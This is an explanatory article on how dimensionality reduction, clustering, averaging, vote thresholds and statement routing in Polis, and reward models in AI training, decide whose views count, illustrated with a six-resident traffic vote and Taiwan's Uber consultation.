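# How dimensionality reduction, clustering and averaging decide whose views count in preference aggregation

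## What does it mean to compress many people's views?

Preference aggregation combines many people's judgments into one usable result, such as a winner, a ranking or a score. Elections and opinion polls are old forms of it. A newer one is Polis, an open-source web platform from 2012. Its users write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. They then see a two-dimensional map of the participants, divided into two to five opinion groups. Governments in Taiwan, Finland and the United Kingdom have used Polis to consult people, according to *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations. Companies that train language models also aggregate preferences by asking people which of two answers is better and reducing the replies to a single score per answer.

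Dimensionality reduction, clustering and averaging all compress thousands of votes into something small enough to read or optimise, and differences between people can be lost in the process. Which differences are lost depends on the method, and a table small enough to check by hand can show how.

### Six people and four statements

Suppose a town asks about traffic and six residents vote on four statements. Their answers form a vote matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where +1 means agree and −1 means disagree. A pass would be 0 and an unseen statement would leave an empty cell, but here everyone agrees or disagrees with every statement. The bottom row and the last two columns summarize the same 24 votes in three different ways.

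| | Close the centre to cars | Raise parking charges | Exempt drivers with limited mobility | Run buses after midnight | Position on a line | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 4 | A |
| Bram | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 4 | A |
| Carla | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | A |
| Dirk | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | A |
| Els | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −8 | B |
| Frank | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −4 | B |
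| **Average** | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.33 | +0.33 | | |

The averages are the simplest summary, and they would be enough for a referendum. They show how many people agree, but not who those people are. The closure, the charges and the night buses all score +0.33, yet Els and Frank oppose both the closure and the charges, while Carla and Els oppose the buses. From the bottom row alone, nobody could tell whether the same two people dissent each time or the pair changes.

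A position on a line recovers some of this. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many columns with a few new axes, chosen to keep as much as possible of the variance, the spread of people around the average. For this table, the first axis gives the four columns the weights 2, 2, −1 and 1. A person's position in the table is the weighted sum of their votes minus the group's average sum, which is 2. The closure and the charges get double weight because votes on them always move together, so giving both more weight captures more of the spread. This axis keeps about 56 per cent of the variance.

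It also puts Carla and Dirk at the same point. They disagree about the exemption and the buses, which make up half of the town's questions, but the two disagreements cancel on this axis.

K-means can divide the residents into a chosen number of groups, k, by minimizing the sum of the squared distances from each point to its group's mean. With k set to two, it puts Els and Frank in group B and the other four residents in group A, whether it uses the full table or the line. These groups match the residents' views on the closure and the charges exactly. On the exemption, one in four residents in group A and one in two in group B are in favor, but these summaries don't show that Dirk and Els agree.

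Els and Frank are a *bloc minority* because they differ from the majority along the main line of division. Grouping helps them by showing that the same two people vote together, whereas the averages showed only a third of the vote. Dirk and Els are a *crosscutting minority* because they agree on the exemption but are on opposite sides of the main division. (Political scientists likewise call ethnic and economic divisions crosscutting when each ethnic group contains the same proportions of rich and poor.) Els belongs to both minorities, but the grouping shows only her membership in the first.

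The method can also produce a division that isn't in the votes. Suppose that only Anna, Carla, Dirk and Els had turned up, and that the town had asked only about the exemption and the buses. Their votes on those two statements take all four possible combinations, once each, like the corners of a square. If k-means is set to find two groups, it will split the square in half, either between supporters and opponents of the exemption or between supporters and opponents of the buses. Both splits leave the same total squared distance, so nothing in the votes favours one over the other. Whichever pairs the software reported would be *artificial camps*, opinion groups that the method produced from data with no corresponding separation. Polis runs this risk in practice because, as Gelauff notes, it picks the best number of groups from a range that starts at two, so it cannot report a single group.

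### Three ways of not counting

Some people are missing from the summary because the method excluded them from its data. In the small table, for example, removing Els would shrink both minorities from two in six to one in five. Polis removes participants who voted on fewer than seven statements, since they would otherwise clump around the centre of the map. Its developers call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary" (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). In a Taiwanese consultation about the ride-hailing company Uber, close to 2,000 people took part and submitted nearly 200 statements; after this filter and the moderators' cuts, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained. Polis can also leave out votes from people it keeps. Gelauff counted 180,944 votes on statements that the convener (whoever sets up and moderates the conversation) later rejected, and the software treats such votes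 as zeros when it draws the map. People had cast about nine in ten of these votes; the rest were the automatic "agree" that Polis records for a statement's author.

Other people are in the data, but the method merges them with somebody else, as the line merged Carla with Dirk. Political scientists have argued over how often this happens to American voters. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) point out in *Moderates* that three kinds of people can land in the middle of a liberal–conservative scale: a genuine centrist, a person with strong liberal views on some issues and strong conservative views on others, and a person who answers the survey more or less at random. They built a statistical model to tell the three apart, applied it to surveys of more than 280,000 people, and concluded that one dimension accurately describes the policy views of most, but not all, Americans.

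Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also called *Moderates*, think the model's design made its result almost inevitable. The model allows a line of positions for people whose views follow ideology, but only a single point for people with genuine views that do not, so it tends to place anyone far from that point on the line by default. They simulated 2,500 voters answering 100 questions, with views that varied along two correlated dimensions, such as social and economic issues. The model classified voters who were liberal on the first dimension and conservative on the second differently from voters with the reverse combination. It recognised one of these groups as non-ideological but placed the other in the middle of the ideological scale, as moderates. The geometric argument looks sound, but it does not establish how many real centrists there are, and Broockman and Lauderdale say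 only that the original conclusion remains in doubt. Both sides agree that a middling score can hide strong and opposite views, which is the premise that matters for aggregation.

A person may also be visible in the summary and still have no effect on what happens. If the town adopts every statement that a majority supports, the closure, the charges and the buses pass, and the exemption fails. All four results stay the same if Els and Frank, who have an opinion group to themselves on the map, are removed. In the original Council of the European Economic Community, Luxembourg could never change the outcome of a vote on a Commission proposal. It held one of 17 weighted votes, and a proposal needed twelve, so its vote would matter only if the other members cast exactly eleven in favour. Each of them had either two votes or four, so their total was always even. People in this position need a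 different decision rule, because a better map would not give them any influence.

### One score for everyone

A reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score a language model's responses, compresses views further than any map. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A neural network then learns to give each response a score, with the scores set to make the observed choices as likely as possible. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

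The procedure assumes that one true reward exists and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. That is reasonable if everyone wants the same thing and sometimes makes mistakes, but the reward model fits disagreement in the same way. Suppose two of six people prefer a response about the town's traffic that includes the exemption to one that leaves it out. The model will fit the same gap between the scores as it would if all six preferred the response without the exemption and each chose the other by mistake a third of the time. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that training on diverse people's comparisons amounts to preference aggregation of a "rather intransparent or flawed" kind.

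*Pluralistic alignment* aims to make AI systems serve people whose values differ, instead of following one averaged set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) criticizes preference training for treating human variation as noise when it is signal, and separates three things a pluralistic model might do. A newer survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), illustrates them with a question close to the residents' own, whether the city should expand car-free streets.

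- An *Overton* pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, keep access as it is. Somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a badly drawn boundary gives fringe positions false balance.
- A *steerable* model follows the perspective a user specifies. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it argues coherently from that priority. Here somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label can flatten the people behind it into a stereotype.
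- A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as some population would, perhaps 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. This requires a choice of population, and it reproduces common but harmful opinions in proportion.

An Overton answer would include the exemption that Dirk and Els both want if a third of the town is enough support. A steerable model would defend the exemption when a user asked for that point of view. A distributional model, asked a yes-or-no question about the exemption, would endorse it about one time in three.

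Wu and Bodhwani treat the choice of whose preferences the model should match as separate from the choice among these aims. A model that matches a distribution can still merge different groups' views if the distribution is itself an aggregate. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups are the same size, and an option is preferred by 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other. A model that swaps the two groups' answers reproduces the overall 50–50 split exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

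### Which losses, and who chooses them

Some differences between people have to be dropped, so none of this is an argument against compression itself. Small and colleagues write that "All measurements inherently reduce a high dimensional reality into a handful of observations", and add that political parties do the same when they force voters to give up some positions for the sake of others. Compression also makes large conversations easier to take in. The largest in Gelauff's collection, run by the German movement Aufstehen, drew more than two million votes, too many for any official or participant to read row by row. People can still disagree about which losses are acceptable and who gets to choose them.

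There may be no true collective view against which to measure what compression loses. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, hold that a collective will doesn't exist in any form apart from the procedure that elicits it. A method can offer at most a "reasonable representation", which responds to real changes in what people want, interprets them, and may be mistaken. They would have people use it as guidance and never let it dictate what to do. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of how the procedure can determine the result. In it, 23 voters rank three options, and three respectable voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots.

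Some summaries are still better than others. The rows of a vote matrix don't depend on the method used to summarize them, so anyone can check what a method did to Dirk's four votes. Revel and Pénigaud themselves require representations to be sensitive to real signals. This requirement would rule out an artificial camp, since two contradictory versions of it fit the votes equally well.

In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) makes the fullest case for holding the algorithms themselves to a democratic standard. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, he defines democratic policy as policy that responds to citizens' preferences while treating them as political equals. Online deliberation among tens of thousands of people is too large to run by hand, so algorithms determine who says what and when, much as rules of order do in a parliament. If the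 process must be equal and inclusive, the algorithms must be too, and designers have to define inclusion mathematically before anyone can judge whether a platform achieves it.

Grossi then checks whether the standard tools meet that demand. When Polis fills an empty cell with the statement's average, it attributes to people attitudes they never expressed. PCA minimises the total squared distance between participants and their places on the map, but it guarantees nothing for any particular person or group. K-means also minimises a total, so it can leave someone far from the centre of the group that is supposed to describe them. Among the residents, Dirk's squared distance from the mean of group A is 2.5, while Anna's is 0.5. Grossi suggests keeping the aim of losing little information and adding representation guarantees as constraints, and he expects more than one defensible way to do this.

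Grossi's argument shows that these methods lack a democratic justification, but not that they could never have one. The Polis developers state a democratic purpose, to preserve opinion groups and respect minority dissent, and whether the mathematics achieves it is an empirical question. Existing platforms also have more trouble meeting Grossi's standard than he acknowledges. He is wary of using large language models for deliberation because a computation that nobody can replicate in practice cannot be justified to the people it affects. Yet Gelauff could not reproduce the opinion groups Polis had reported, even with its open code and exported votes, because each calculation starts from the state left by the previous one and the export includes only the final state.

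Developers set the permitted number of groups and the formula that determines which statements people see first. Conveners write the opening statements, a median of 23 in Gelauff's data, and admit or reject what participants add. Participants vote within those limits. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis once a conversation closes and to state their priorities. That would shift some of these choices from developers to conveners, but Dirk and Els would depend on other people's choices as much as before.

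## How does Polis turn votes into opinion groups?

The best-known Polis consultation asked how Taiwan should regulate Uber. It was part of vTaiwan, a participatory rule-making process that civic technologists set up after the Sunflower protest movement. Small and colleagues date it to 2015, while Gelauff gives 2018, the year of the report he cites. The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of different regions and genders. About 100 participants wrote statements, and moderators removed any that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. After moderation and the seven-vote filter, 1,238 of nearly 2,000 participants and 98 of nearly 200 statements remained.

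The vote matrix had about 121,000 cells, and the software filled the empty ones with each statement's average vote. The engine, the part of Polis that does the mathematics, uses only this matrix, not the wording of the statements or any information about who the participants are.

### From 98 columns to two axes

Polis finds the two PCA axes of its map by *power iteration*. It starts with a trial weight for each statement and uses the weights to score every participant. It then gives each statement a new weight based on how strongly the votes on it vary with those scores, and repeats the scoring and reweighting. Each pass brings the weights closer to the direction in which participants differ most. For the six residents and their four statements about traffic, four passes from equal weights give 2, 2, −0.92 and 0.98, close to the exact answer of 2, 2, −1 and 1.

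The engine then removes the differences that this axis accounts for and repeats the procedure to find a second axis. For the residents, the second axis's weights are 1, 1, 2 and −2. The two axes together keep 81 per cent of the variance, but Carla and Dirk are still at the same point.

In the Uber consultation, the first axis captured 22 per cent of the variance and separated supporters of Uber from opponents. This was a strong pattern, because if 98 unrelated statements had divided people equally, each axis would have captured about 1 per cent. The second axis captured only 6.2 per cent. It seemed to follow attitudes to regulation and was largely independent of views on Uber. The map therefore leaves out almost 72 per cent of the variance, although some of that is surely noise in individual answers.

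Small and colleagues attribute the sharp drop between the axes to the fact that most people supported regulation. PCA finds the directions in which votes vary most, and votes on a statement that everyone supports don't vary. A PCA map therefore mainly shows what people disagree on, no matter how much they agree on. The map also gave Small and colleagues the impression that the people most opposed to regulation held firmer views on Uber, for or against.

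### From points to groups

Next, the engine runs k-means twice. K-means starts with k trial centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The preliminary run uses 100 centres. Small and colleagues describe this run mainly as a way to reduce the data the software must send whenever the map changes. The median conversation in Gelauff's collection had 332 participants, so each cluster would hold about three people on average. In the largest conversation, with more than 33,000 participants, the average would be over 300.

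The later run sorts the small clusters into opinion groups. Two people in the same small cluster therefore always end up in the same opinion group. The engine tries several values of k, starting at two, and compares the results by their silhouette coefficient. For each point, this takes the average distance *a* to the other points in its own group and the average distance *b* to the points in the nearest other group:

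silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score is close to 1 when a point lies much nearer to its own group than to any other, and negative when it lies nearer to another group. On the residents' line, Anna is on average 1.33 from the rest of group A and 10 from group B, so her silhouette is 0.87. Frank's is only 0.43, because he is 4 from Els and on average 7 from the members of group A. If anyone alone in a group scores zero, the average over all six residents is 0.74 for two groups, 0.54 for three and 0.67 for four, so two groups is the best choice.

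A cap limits how many groups the engine can try. From the source code, Gelauff gives the largest permitted k as

min(5, 2 + floor(count / 12))

where *count* is the number of points to be grouped and *floor* means rounding down. With fewer than 12 points, two groups are the only option. Three become possible at 12 points, four at 24 and five at 36. The cap was five in every conversation Gelauff analysed, so the limit that mattered in practice was the minimum of two. The engine never considers a single group, and the silhouette could not assess one anyway, because it needs a second group to measure the distance to.

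Polis sorted participants in the Uber consultation into two groups, one in favour of Uber and similar apps and one opposed. This split matches the first axis and is unsurprising, since the consultation invited both taxi drivers and Uber drivers.

### Why the order of events matters

Polis updates its map while people are still voting. Early in a conversation, a handful of votes can change which number of groups, k, scores best, and groups that kept splitting and merging would confuse participants. Polis therefore switches to a new k only after that k has scored best four times in a row.

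Each update also starts from the results of the last one, which programmers call a *warm start*. The engine reuses the old axes as the first guess for power iteration and the old centres as the first guess for both rounds of k-means. If only a few votes have arrived, the old answer is nearly right and a few passes will correct it.

The drawback is that the groups can depend on the conversation's history as well as the votes. K-means stops once it cannot improve the grouping by moving points to nearer centres, and the result depends on where it started. As long as the votes of the four residents at the corners of the square stay the same, a warm start will keep whichever of the two equally good splits k-means reached first.

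Gelauff measured how much this history matters by recomputing the number of groups in 112 conversations from the final votes, keeping the engine's other rules but dropping the warm start. His number matched Polis's in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Polis had reported two groups in about 75 per cent of conversations and five groups in 2.6 per cent, while the recomputation gave two groups in 62.5 per cent and five in 10.7 per cent. He doesn't claim that either set of numbers is more correct. Chance explains little of the difference, because 97.8 per cent of repeated runs gave identical results when he varied the random starting point of the first PCA across 180 conversations.

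Polis's tendency to find two groups may come partly from how conversations begin. When there are only a few participants, the cap on the number of groups allows only two. A larger number must then come out best four times in a row before Polis switches to it. Gelauff doesn't test this explanation.

### How Polis describes a group

A group is only a list of participants until somebody knows what its members think. Polis describes each group by its *representative statements*, the ones that best distinguish its members from everyone else. For a group *g*, a statement *c* and a type of vote *v*, such as "agree", it first estimates how likely a member is to cast that vote:

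P(*g*, *c*) = (1 + number in *g* who cast vote *v* on *c*) / (2 + number in *g* who voted on *c*)

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when few people have voted, so a statement can't reach 100 per cent on the strength of two votes. Dividing this estimate by the same estimate for everyone outside the group gives the representativeness:

R = P(*g*, *c*) / P(everyone outside *g*, *c*)

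Polis then multiplies R by a test statistic, *z*, which is larger when the difference between the two rates is less likely to be due to chance. On its *Representative Comments* page, the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, calls the product a "mashup number" that combines the size of a difference with confidence in it. The engine also smooths the test by adding 1 to all four counts before comparing the rates, according to jucor (2026), a contributor to the Polis code.

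Suppose the town's conversation grows to 120 people, with 80 in group A and 40 in group B, and everyone votes on two of the statements. In group A, 60 of the 80 members want higher parking charges, as do 10 of the 40 in group B. P for agreement is 61/82, or 0.74, in group A and 11/42, or 0.26, outside it, so R is 2.84. Multiplying R by *z*, which is 5.14, gives 14.6.

The exemption for drivers with limited mobility has 40 supporters, 20 in each group. The table gives the scores for both statements.

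| Group and vote | In the group | Outside it | R | *z* | R × *z* | Score in the running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A agrees with higher parking charges | 60 of 80 | 10 of 40 | 2.84 | 5.14 | 14.6 | 49.5 |
| B agrees with the exemption | 20 of 40 | 20 of 80 | 1.95 | 2.78 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| A disagrees with the exemption | 60 of 80 | 20 of 40 | 1.49 | 2.68 | 4.0 | 13.5 |

The table has a last column because the published formula differs slightly from the one in use. *Fix D7* (jucor, 2026), a proposed correction to a newer version of the code, describes the original engine as multiplying four numbers: R, its test statistic *z*, the voting rate inside the group, and a separate test statistic for whether that rate exceeds one half. If any of the four is close to zero, the score becomes small. Because exactly half of group B supports the exemption, that statement scores 5.4 under the published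 formula but 0.4 in the running code.

A third of the town wants the exemption, but support for it doesn't count as representative of either group. Opposition to it can even be listed as a view of group A, which contains half of the supporters. The stricter formula makes sense for its purpose, since a statement that splits a group evenly describes that group badly. However, showing a minority that is spread across both groups requires a different kind of list.

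Accounts also differ on what goes on the list. Small and colleagues say that Polis lists statements a group disagrees with only if it finds none the group agrees with. Red Dwarf, an independent Python version of the Polis calculations, includes code meant to match Polis's output. According to its *API Reference*, this code selects up to five statements per group from both kinds and lists agreements first.

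In Taiwan, the statements representing Uber's opponents included demands that UberX, one of the company's services, shut down at once, and complaints about unfair competition and risks to public safety. Those representing its supporters included praise for Uber drivers' manners and safer driving, and the view that existing protections for passengers were sufficient. The supporters' list also included "I have used Uber in places outside of Taiwan" and a statement about having paid Uber's higher prices at busy times. These two statements describe people's experiences rather than their opinions on policy, but they distinguish the group well, and a method that uses only votes cannot treat them differently from opinions.

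### What the two sides agreed on

Many statements in the Uber consultation won broad support from both groups. Participants wanted safety to come first, drivers to carry liability insurance, and regulation to be fair and not protect vested interests. They thought ride-sharing could reduce waste and create flexible jobs, and that the quality of taxi services varied too much. One especially popular statement was that the government should face the challenge from Uber while improving its supervision of taxis, so that passengers and taxi drivers could enjoy the same quality of service. Polis can find such statements by ranking all statements by group-aware consensus, which is the product of every group's estimated agreement rate.

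Wording made a large difference to whether the groups agreed. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they accepted that taxi services could improve. The groups disagreed about whether Uber already had enough regulation and whether its drivers were safer, but agreed that regulation should be fair and that safety was a priority. Small and colleagues take this as evidence for letting participants write the statements, since a fixed questionnaire could easily have missed the versions that people agreed on. That seems right, though those versions are also vaguer. Nearly everyone can support fair regulation while meaning different things by it. vTaiwan followed the vote with face-to-face meetings before any law was drafted, so the details were not left to the vote.

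### Why the designers chose these methods

Because the engine uses only votes, it works the same way in every language. Polis worked in Traditional Chinese without changes, and Small and colleagues point out that the same mathematics would work if people voted on pictures or recordings. Using only votes also avoids the biases that a model of the statements' meaning could introduce.

Speed was another reason, because participants can watch the map change as they vote. The 100 small clusters and the warm start both reduce the computation needed for each update. For conversations with more than 10,000 participants or 5,000 statements, the engine switches to a version of PCA that works in batches, according to *Deep analysis of Python-Clojure discrepancies and fix plan*, a set of technical notes from the Polis project.

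The designers also wanted groups that people could understand. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that k-means is old and "very limited in the kinds of patterns it can find", but defends it as predictable and easy to interpret. It argues that a few groups and their key statements allow a more coherent story than thousands of separate votes. It also says there is "no one 'right way' to detect opinion groups", and lists a framework for weighing the alternatives among the organisation's main goals.

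The most distinctive reason is that the designers expected people to break political deadlocks more easily if they could see their groups and common ground in real time. They drew on nonviolent communication, a method for resolving conflicts. The Uber case is consistent with this hypothesis but does not test it, because nobody ran the same consultation without the map. Small and colleagues acknowledge that no study had measured how the different displays affect behaviour. They also report that the full map appealed to younger, more educated and more technically confident audiences but put others off, so conveners can choose a simpler display or none.

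Several of these reasons apply only while a conversation is open. A stable display helps people watching the map, and quick updates matter while votes are still arriving. Neither improves the final report, which still uses the groups that these choices helped to produce. Once voting ends, an analyst would have time to try many starting points and compare the results.

### Who still uses the original engine

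Other projects have rebuilt Polis's calculations, including Brazil's Pentano in 2017. Red Dwarf now reproduces the classic Polis method from raw votes and also offers alternatives to PCA and k-means. The company behind Agora Citizen Network, a Polis-like platform, sponsors Red Dwarf.

Gelauff reports that by August 2026 two platforms, Agora and Voxit, had switched from the original engine to Red Dwarf to compute their opinion groups. Voxit serves Finland's national deployment. Many other platforms still run Polis's own software or a copy of it, including Taiwan's polis.tw, the Slovak organisation DEMDIS and a version for the UK Department for Education.

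By default, the new engine Red Dwarf also uses PCA and k-means, tries two to five groups and picks among them by silhouette score, so it cannot report a single group either. Unlike Polis, it takes its starting centres from the current data unless the user supplies others, so the same map always gives the same default starting centres, whatever happened earlier in the conversation. Agora also offers other methods and lets participants choose which statements to vote on next.

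Polis is preparing its own replacement for the old engine, written in Python. The project's technical notes treat the old engine as the correct reference and list features missing from the new one, including the rule that a new k must win four times. The correction jucor proposed in March 2026 addressed a more basic error in how the new code ranked the statements a group rejected. Part of the formula gave higher scores to statements that *fewer* members had rejected.

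## How do missing votes and the order of statements change who is on the map?

Most cells in a large Polis vote matrix are empty. In the Uber consultation, 1,921 people cast 49,996 votes on 197 statements, filling 13 per cent of the matrix (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*). Filtering left about 121,000 cells. Even if all the votes had been in those cells, the software would have had to fill in 59 per cent of them.

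Much of the evidence on how such gaps arise comes from Gelauff's collection of Polis conversations. Polis has no public index, so he searched the web and digital archives for mentions of conversations and for pages that looked like Polis reports. He found 329 data exports. He removed 56 duplicates and three demonstrations or near-empty conversations, then added one conversation published as a spreadsheet, which left 271 conversations with 8.6 million votes. For detailed analysis he dropped 94 with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear period of voting, two with suspect votes and six that he quarantined. The remaining 119 contain 6,540,474 votes cast on 43,542 statements while the consultations were under way.

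These conversations aren't a random sample of how people use Polis, because they include only those whose data conveners made public, and DEMDIS in Slovakia ran 22 of them. The exports also rarely record when moderators acted or which statements each participant saw, so Gelauff had to infer much of this from the timing of votes.

### Whom the seven-vote rule leaves out

Polis normally maps only people who have voted at least seven times. jucor (2026), in *IGNORE -- crash from spr#2495*, gives the original engine's threshold as seven or the number of statements, whichever is lower. According to Gelauff, people who had answered every statement at some point also qualify, and Polis makes an exception for very small conversations. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls the number "magic" and says the threshold is sometimes stricter. An earlier version of the new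 Python engine required seven votes plus a tenth of the square root of the number of statements, or 8.8 votes in a conversation with 314 statements.

The seven-vote minimum can remove more than half of the participants. In *Why is there 109 people voted but only 49 grouped?*, Polis user CIVITAS-John asked what had happened to the other 60, and the only reply referred to this minimum.

In Gelauff's data, the participant at the 25th percentile cast six votes in a first session, and the one at the 10th percentile cast one. Some participants come back and vote again, so the share that Polis excludes may be less than a quarter. Of about 113,000 participants, 12,380 returned for a second session. Even if all of them had cast six votes or fewer the first time and then reached seven, about one participant in seven would still have fallen short, apart from any who had answered every statement available.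 The true share is probably higher, since many returning participants must have reached seven the first time. However, almost 30 per cent of the participants in these figures come from the largest conversation, so we can't infer much from them about a typical one. Polis also identifies people by a browser cookie, so someone who votes four times on a phone and four times on a laptop may count as two excluded participants.

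*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025), which uses 18 Polis datasets, reports that often up to a third of voters respond to only one statement, frequently their own. Polis automatically records an "agree" from each statement's author, so some of these people may never have actively voted.

The number of people who leave early matters less than whether their opinions differ from those of the people who stay. In the town of 120 people, 40 wanted an exemption for drivers with limited mobility. If ten of them left after six votes and everyone else stayed, support for the exemption on the map would fall from 33 to 27 per cent. Gelauff doesn't compare the opinions of people above and below the threshold, but he finds that participants take about 10 per cent longer to vote when they disagree with the majority. People in a minority may therefore vote on slightly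 fewer statements in the same time, though that difference alone is too small to push many of them below seven votes.

### What happens to an empty cell

Polis fills in each missing vote with the statement's average vote. PCA then subtracts that average, so the missing vote becomes zero and doesn't move the participant away from the centre of the map. Fowler, Hill and colleagues distinguished three kinds of people who land in the middle of a political scale. Missing votes add a fourth kind, people with strong views who haven't answered many questions.

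To correct for this, Polis multiplies each participant's position by

√(*C* / *Cp*)

where *C* is the number of statements and *Cp* is the number on which the participant has voted. Someone with 10 votes out of 100 is moved outwards by a factor of √10, or 3.16, while someone who has answered everything stays in place. The reasoning is that a tenth of the statements reveals about a tenth of a person's possible variation. Small and colleagues found that multiplying by the full ratio, 10 in this case, placed too much trust in the first few votes, so they took the square root.

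The result depends on which statements come first. Suppose a seventh resident, Gerda, joins the original six and shares all of Carla's opinions. She supports the closure and higher parking charges, and opposes the exemption and night buses. With the weights and averages from the original table, Gerda's position changes as follows.

| Statements Gerda has answered | Before correction | Factor | On the line |
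|---|---|---|---|
| The closure and the charges | 2.67 | 1.41 | 3.77 |
| The exemption and the buses | −0.67 | 1.41 | −0.94 |
| All four | 2 | 1 | 2 |

She lands close to Anna and Bram, who are at 4, if she answers the town's most divisive questions first, and on the opposite side of the centre if she answers the other two first. She reaches Carla's position only after answering every question.

The correction assumes that a participant's answers are a fair sample of the whole list. Polis breaks this assumption because its *routing*, the process that chooses which statements to show, favours statements with a large influence on the axes. The first votes then reveal more than their share of a person's position, and the correction can push that person too far out. Small and colleagues acknowledge this and also report a bug with the opposite effect, which they promised to fix in a later release.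 The software counted rejected statements as answered, so if moderators had rejected 50 of 100 statements, a participant with ten real votes would seem to have sixty, and the factor would be only 1.29.

There is no similar correction for statements that few people have seen. If a fifth of participants vote on a statement and the software fills in the missing votes with the average, the column has only a fifth of the variance it would have if everyone had voted and the votes had split the same way. Correlations between statements also weaken. Suppose two statements each get votes from a random fifth of participants, and everyone who votes on both votes the same way on both. Their correlation should be 1, but in the filled matrix it is about 0.2, because most people who voted on one statement have an average in place of a vote on the other.

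According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix*, the algorithms can find patterns even when participants haven't seen every statement. That is plausible for a broad division like the one over Uber, which many statements reflected. A minority whose members agree on only two or three late statements leaves a much weaker pattern.

The number of statements heavily affects how many cells stay empty. Gelauff separates conversations in which people answered most of the available statements from open-ended ones with too many statements to finish. The median participant answered 93 per cent of the available statements in the first kind and 15 per cent in the second. Both spent 226 seconds, but participants with the shorter list cast 33 votes and the others 27. Across all conversations, those with 10 per cent more statements had only about 2 per cent more votes per participant. At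 that rate, a convener who doubled the number of statements would get about 14 per cent more votes from each person, spread over twice as many columns. Gelauff cautions that these comparisons are between different conversations and don't establish cause.

### Can better guesses solve the problem?

Grossi objects that filled cells credit people with attitudes they never expressed, but this applies to only part of what Polis reports. Each group's agreement rates count only real votes, so filled cells don't directly change a statement's reported support. They do affect where people are on the map, and therefore which group their votes count towards.

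More complex methods make the guesses more specific. Small and colleagues call their correction "somewhat ad hoc" and point to Stéphane Dray and Julie Josse's survey of PCA methods for incomplete data. One such method, iterative PCA, also starts with averages as its guesses. It then calculates the axes, replaces each guess with the value those axes predict for that person, and repeats until the guesses stop changing. The axes then have to fit only the real votes. This should give a better map if opinions really follow a few axes, but it is even more open to Grossi's objection, because it predicts what each individual thinks.

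Lequeu and colleagues tested whether methods that predict individual votes accurately also preserve the overall pattern of opinion. They took 14 consultations from Polis, Remesh and Make.org, hid 15 per cent of the votes, and compared several ways of predicting them. Some methods used similarities between voters, some used the wording of statements, and one used a language model. The most accurate method overall, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and statements, ranked fifth at preserving approval rates and sixth at preserving the views of particular groups. No method produced statistically plausible approval rates for more than 95 per cent of the statements in any consultation.

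For the average statement, even the best method misjudged approval in at least one group by about 22 percentage points. Some of that is probably noise, since two of the three consultations behind this figure had fewer than six votes per statement. Groups based on the completed matrix also matched those based on the real votes poorly. The best average score was 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. Either grouping could be wrong, because the real votes were incomplete.

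The comparison didn't include Polis's method of filling in missing votes with each statement's average. This leaves the statement's overall average unchanged but pulls every group's average towards it. If a fifth of a group saw a statement and 75 per cent of them agreed, compared with 50 per cent of all voters, filling in the missing votes would put the group's agreement at 55 per cent.

Votes may also be missing for reasons connected to what the votes would have been. *Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (2025) describes a method that models such reasons and tests it on United States Senate votes from 2009 to 2014. The method did about 2 to 7 per cent better than the best rival on a measure of how well it ranked votes. But the Senate table was roughly 70 per cent full, so the result may not carry over to a table like Uber's.

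Polis has one advantage over the Senate here, because its software determines which statements people see. Gelauff recommends that platforms record which statements each participant saw and how likely each was to be shown. Analysts could then give extra weight to votes on statements that rarely appeared, instead of guessing why votes are missing.

### How Polis chooses the next statement

Polis shows one statement at a time and picks it by a weighted lottery. For a statement with *S* votes, the weight is

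priority = [*a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *a* is the smoothed agreement rate, (agreements + 1) / (*S* + 2), and *p* is the smoothed pass rate, calculated the same way. *E*, the extremity, measures how far the statement lies from the centre of the map, so it is large for statements that separate people along the two axes. The last factor raises the priority of new statements. It is 9 before anyone has voted, 5 after five votes and 3 after ten. A statement's chance of appearing next is its share of the total priority of all statements still waiting to be shown.

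The formula counts disagreement only as a lack of agreement. If two statements have equal extremity and ten votes each, and everyone supported the first and rejected the second, their values of *a* are 11/12 and 1/12. All the other factors are the same. The ratio is 11, and squaring it makes the supported statement 121 times as likely to appear. After 30 such votes each, the values are 31/32 and 1/32, and the supported statement is 31², or 961, times as likely to appear.

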